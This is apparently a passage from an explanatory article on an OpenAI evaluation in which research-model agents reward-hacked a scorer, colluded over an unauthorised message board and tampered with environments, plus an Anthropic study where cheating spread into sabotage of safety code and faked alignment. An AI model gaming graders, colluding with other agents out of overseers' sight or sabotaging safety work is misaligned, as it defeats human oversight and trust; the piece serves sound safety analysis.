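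Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. Within hours, the group worked out how to compute the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and would have accepted the computed flags, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

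OpenAI gives a slightly different account, naming attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. But it also reports that most agents already had the right flag and continued because of what they believed about the grader. Both accounts describe reward hacking.

Some agents went beyond trading favours and ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others cheat. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that the group's research would be useful and partly to a general inclination to help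 "peers". A few agents read the board and refused to take part.

### What OpenAI traces to training

ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the agents' scores did not update the model. Any habits the agents brought to it came from earlier training. To find where these habits began, OpenAI used other models to search the written reasoning from past training runs. It reports two habits that training had strengthened.

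One behavior was cheating by tampering with the computer environment. In an example from OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the software and received a high reward. Probing for such flaws became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

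The other was unauthorised communication. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents later found such notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to reply. OpenAI believes that agents first generalised this behaviour from training with the official collaboration tool, where working with others is beneficial, and that further training reinforced it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

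The tasks also influenced agents' use of the message board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

The arithmetic of GRPO gives some support to the idea that the habit of sharing came from cooperative training. Suppose eight agents attempt the same task separately, each for its own reward of 0 or 1, and one of them finds the answer. (OpenAI may use a different algorithm, so this is only an illustration.)

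| What the successful agent does | Agents that succeed | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer to itself | 1 of 8 | +2.65 |
| Shares it with three others | 4 of 8 | +1.00 |
| Shares it with all the others | 8 of 8 | 0 |

An agent benefits from reading other agents' notes, but giving an answer to a rival in the same group lowers its own advantage. Helping an agent on a different task has no effect on the helper's advantage unless the other agent helps in return. Training with individual rewards would therefore make agents more ready to seek help than to give it. In July, by contrast, agents with identical tasks formed teams, and some gave up their own chances for the group. Agents could learn this behaviour from a shared reward or from the human writing used in pretraining, which contains many examples of people helping each other.

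### Whether training together caused it

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but untested. The obvious test is to train the same model without the multi-agent samples, place it in the same faulty environment with the same impossible tasks, and count how many agents begin to cooperate. OpenAI has reported no such comparison. The outside investigators did not check the explanation either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

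There is also a simpler explanation for what happened in July. The research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open, so its agents may have repeated something they had practised. Training with the collaboration tool might explain the first notes in May, but once the board existed, any reward an agent earned by using it would have strengthened the habit.

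The cheating can be explained without multi-agent training. The agent that copied the hidden software worked alone, and agents trained alone in other laboratories have also learned to exploit flaws in a reward. In *LOGIGEN*, for example, a customer-service agent learned to coax extra hints out of a simulated user.

Brown blames misaligned models, not the multi-agent design, according to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己*, a Chinese summary of the Patel interview. He said highly cooperative agents can work together on the right task or jointly optimise a wrong reward. Multi-agent work is his field, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but it fits the evidence. Impossible tasks and a history of rewarded cheating gave the agents a reason to look for a way round the test, and cooperation let them get much further than one agent could have.

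How far the model acted on its training also depended on the setting. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT.

The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any large multi-agent training set-up with leaks would produce such behaviour, or whether it took an unusual training recipe. The METR and Redwood investigation mentions that agents from other companies have reportedly improvised message boards too, which favours the first possibility. But those companies' training methods are also largely secret, so this doesn't show that multi-agent training was the common factor.

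### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

The best evidence that reward hacking can change a model's behaviour more widely comes from single-agent training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to those cheats. One cheat made the test program exit early in a way that looked like success.

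The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Safety training based on ordinary chat removed this misbehavior in conversations but not in agentic tasks.

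Unlike OpenAI's review of its training runs, this study included comparisons. When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to cheat, not just on the reward. The researchers chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable and told the model about the tricks, so the result shows that this spread can happen but doesn't indicate how often it does.

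The study makes it plausible that rewarded cheating alone could have produced agents willing to attack another company. But the July agents' behaviour was narrower. Whenever they tried to falsify their own records, they said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. A habit of cheating on tests that carried over to a harder test would be enough to explain this.

### Changes to the training

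OpenAI stopped all training of the research model on 25 July and temporarily halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In its August reports, it announced several changes to how it trains:

- **Impossible tasks:** graders will reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and will assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.
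- **Other agents:** new training environments will teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.
- **Long tasks:** agents will practise staying within their permissions even when they come across leaked passwords or persuasive peers.
- **Monitoring:** other models will read the agents' reasoning during all reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI will also set thresholds for intervening in a run.

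Rewarding agents for stopping addresses the problem most directly, but it needs an accurate grader, and OpenAI can't be sure which of the 198 unsolved tasks are impossible. If an agent can earn a reward by calling a task broken when it is only difficult, GRPO will teach it to give up, much as the reward in the dining philosophers task favoured doing nothing.

Monitoring has a different weakness. 许 reports that Brown warned in the Patel interview that punishing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning may teach it to hide them. The agents in July mostly wrote openly about what they were doing, so investigators could reconstruct their motives. If the new graders penalise an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, later investigators may have less evidence of its motives.

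OpenAI has published no results showing whether these changes work. It is expanding multi-agent training, and at its developer conference on 29 September it made teams of agents that divide up work a central part of its products, according to 林 (2026) in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*.
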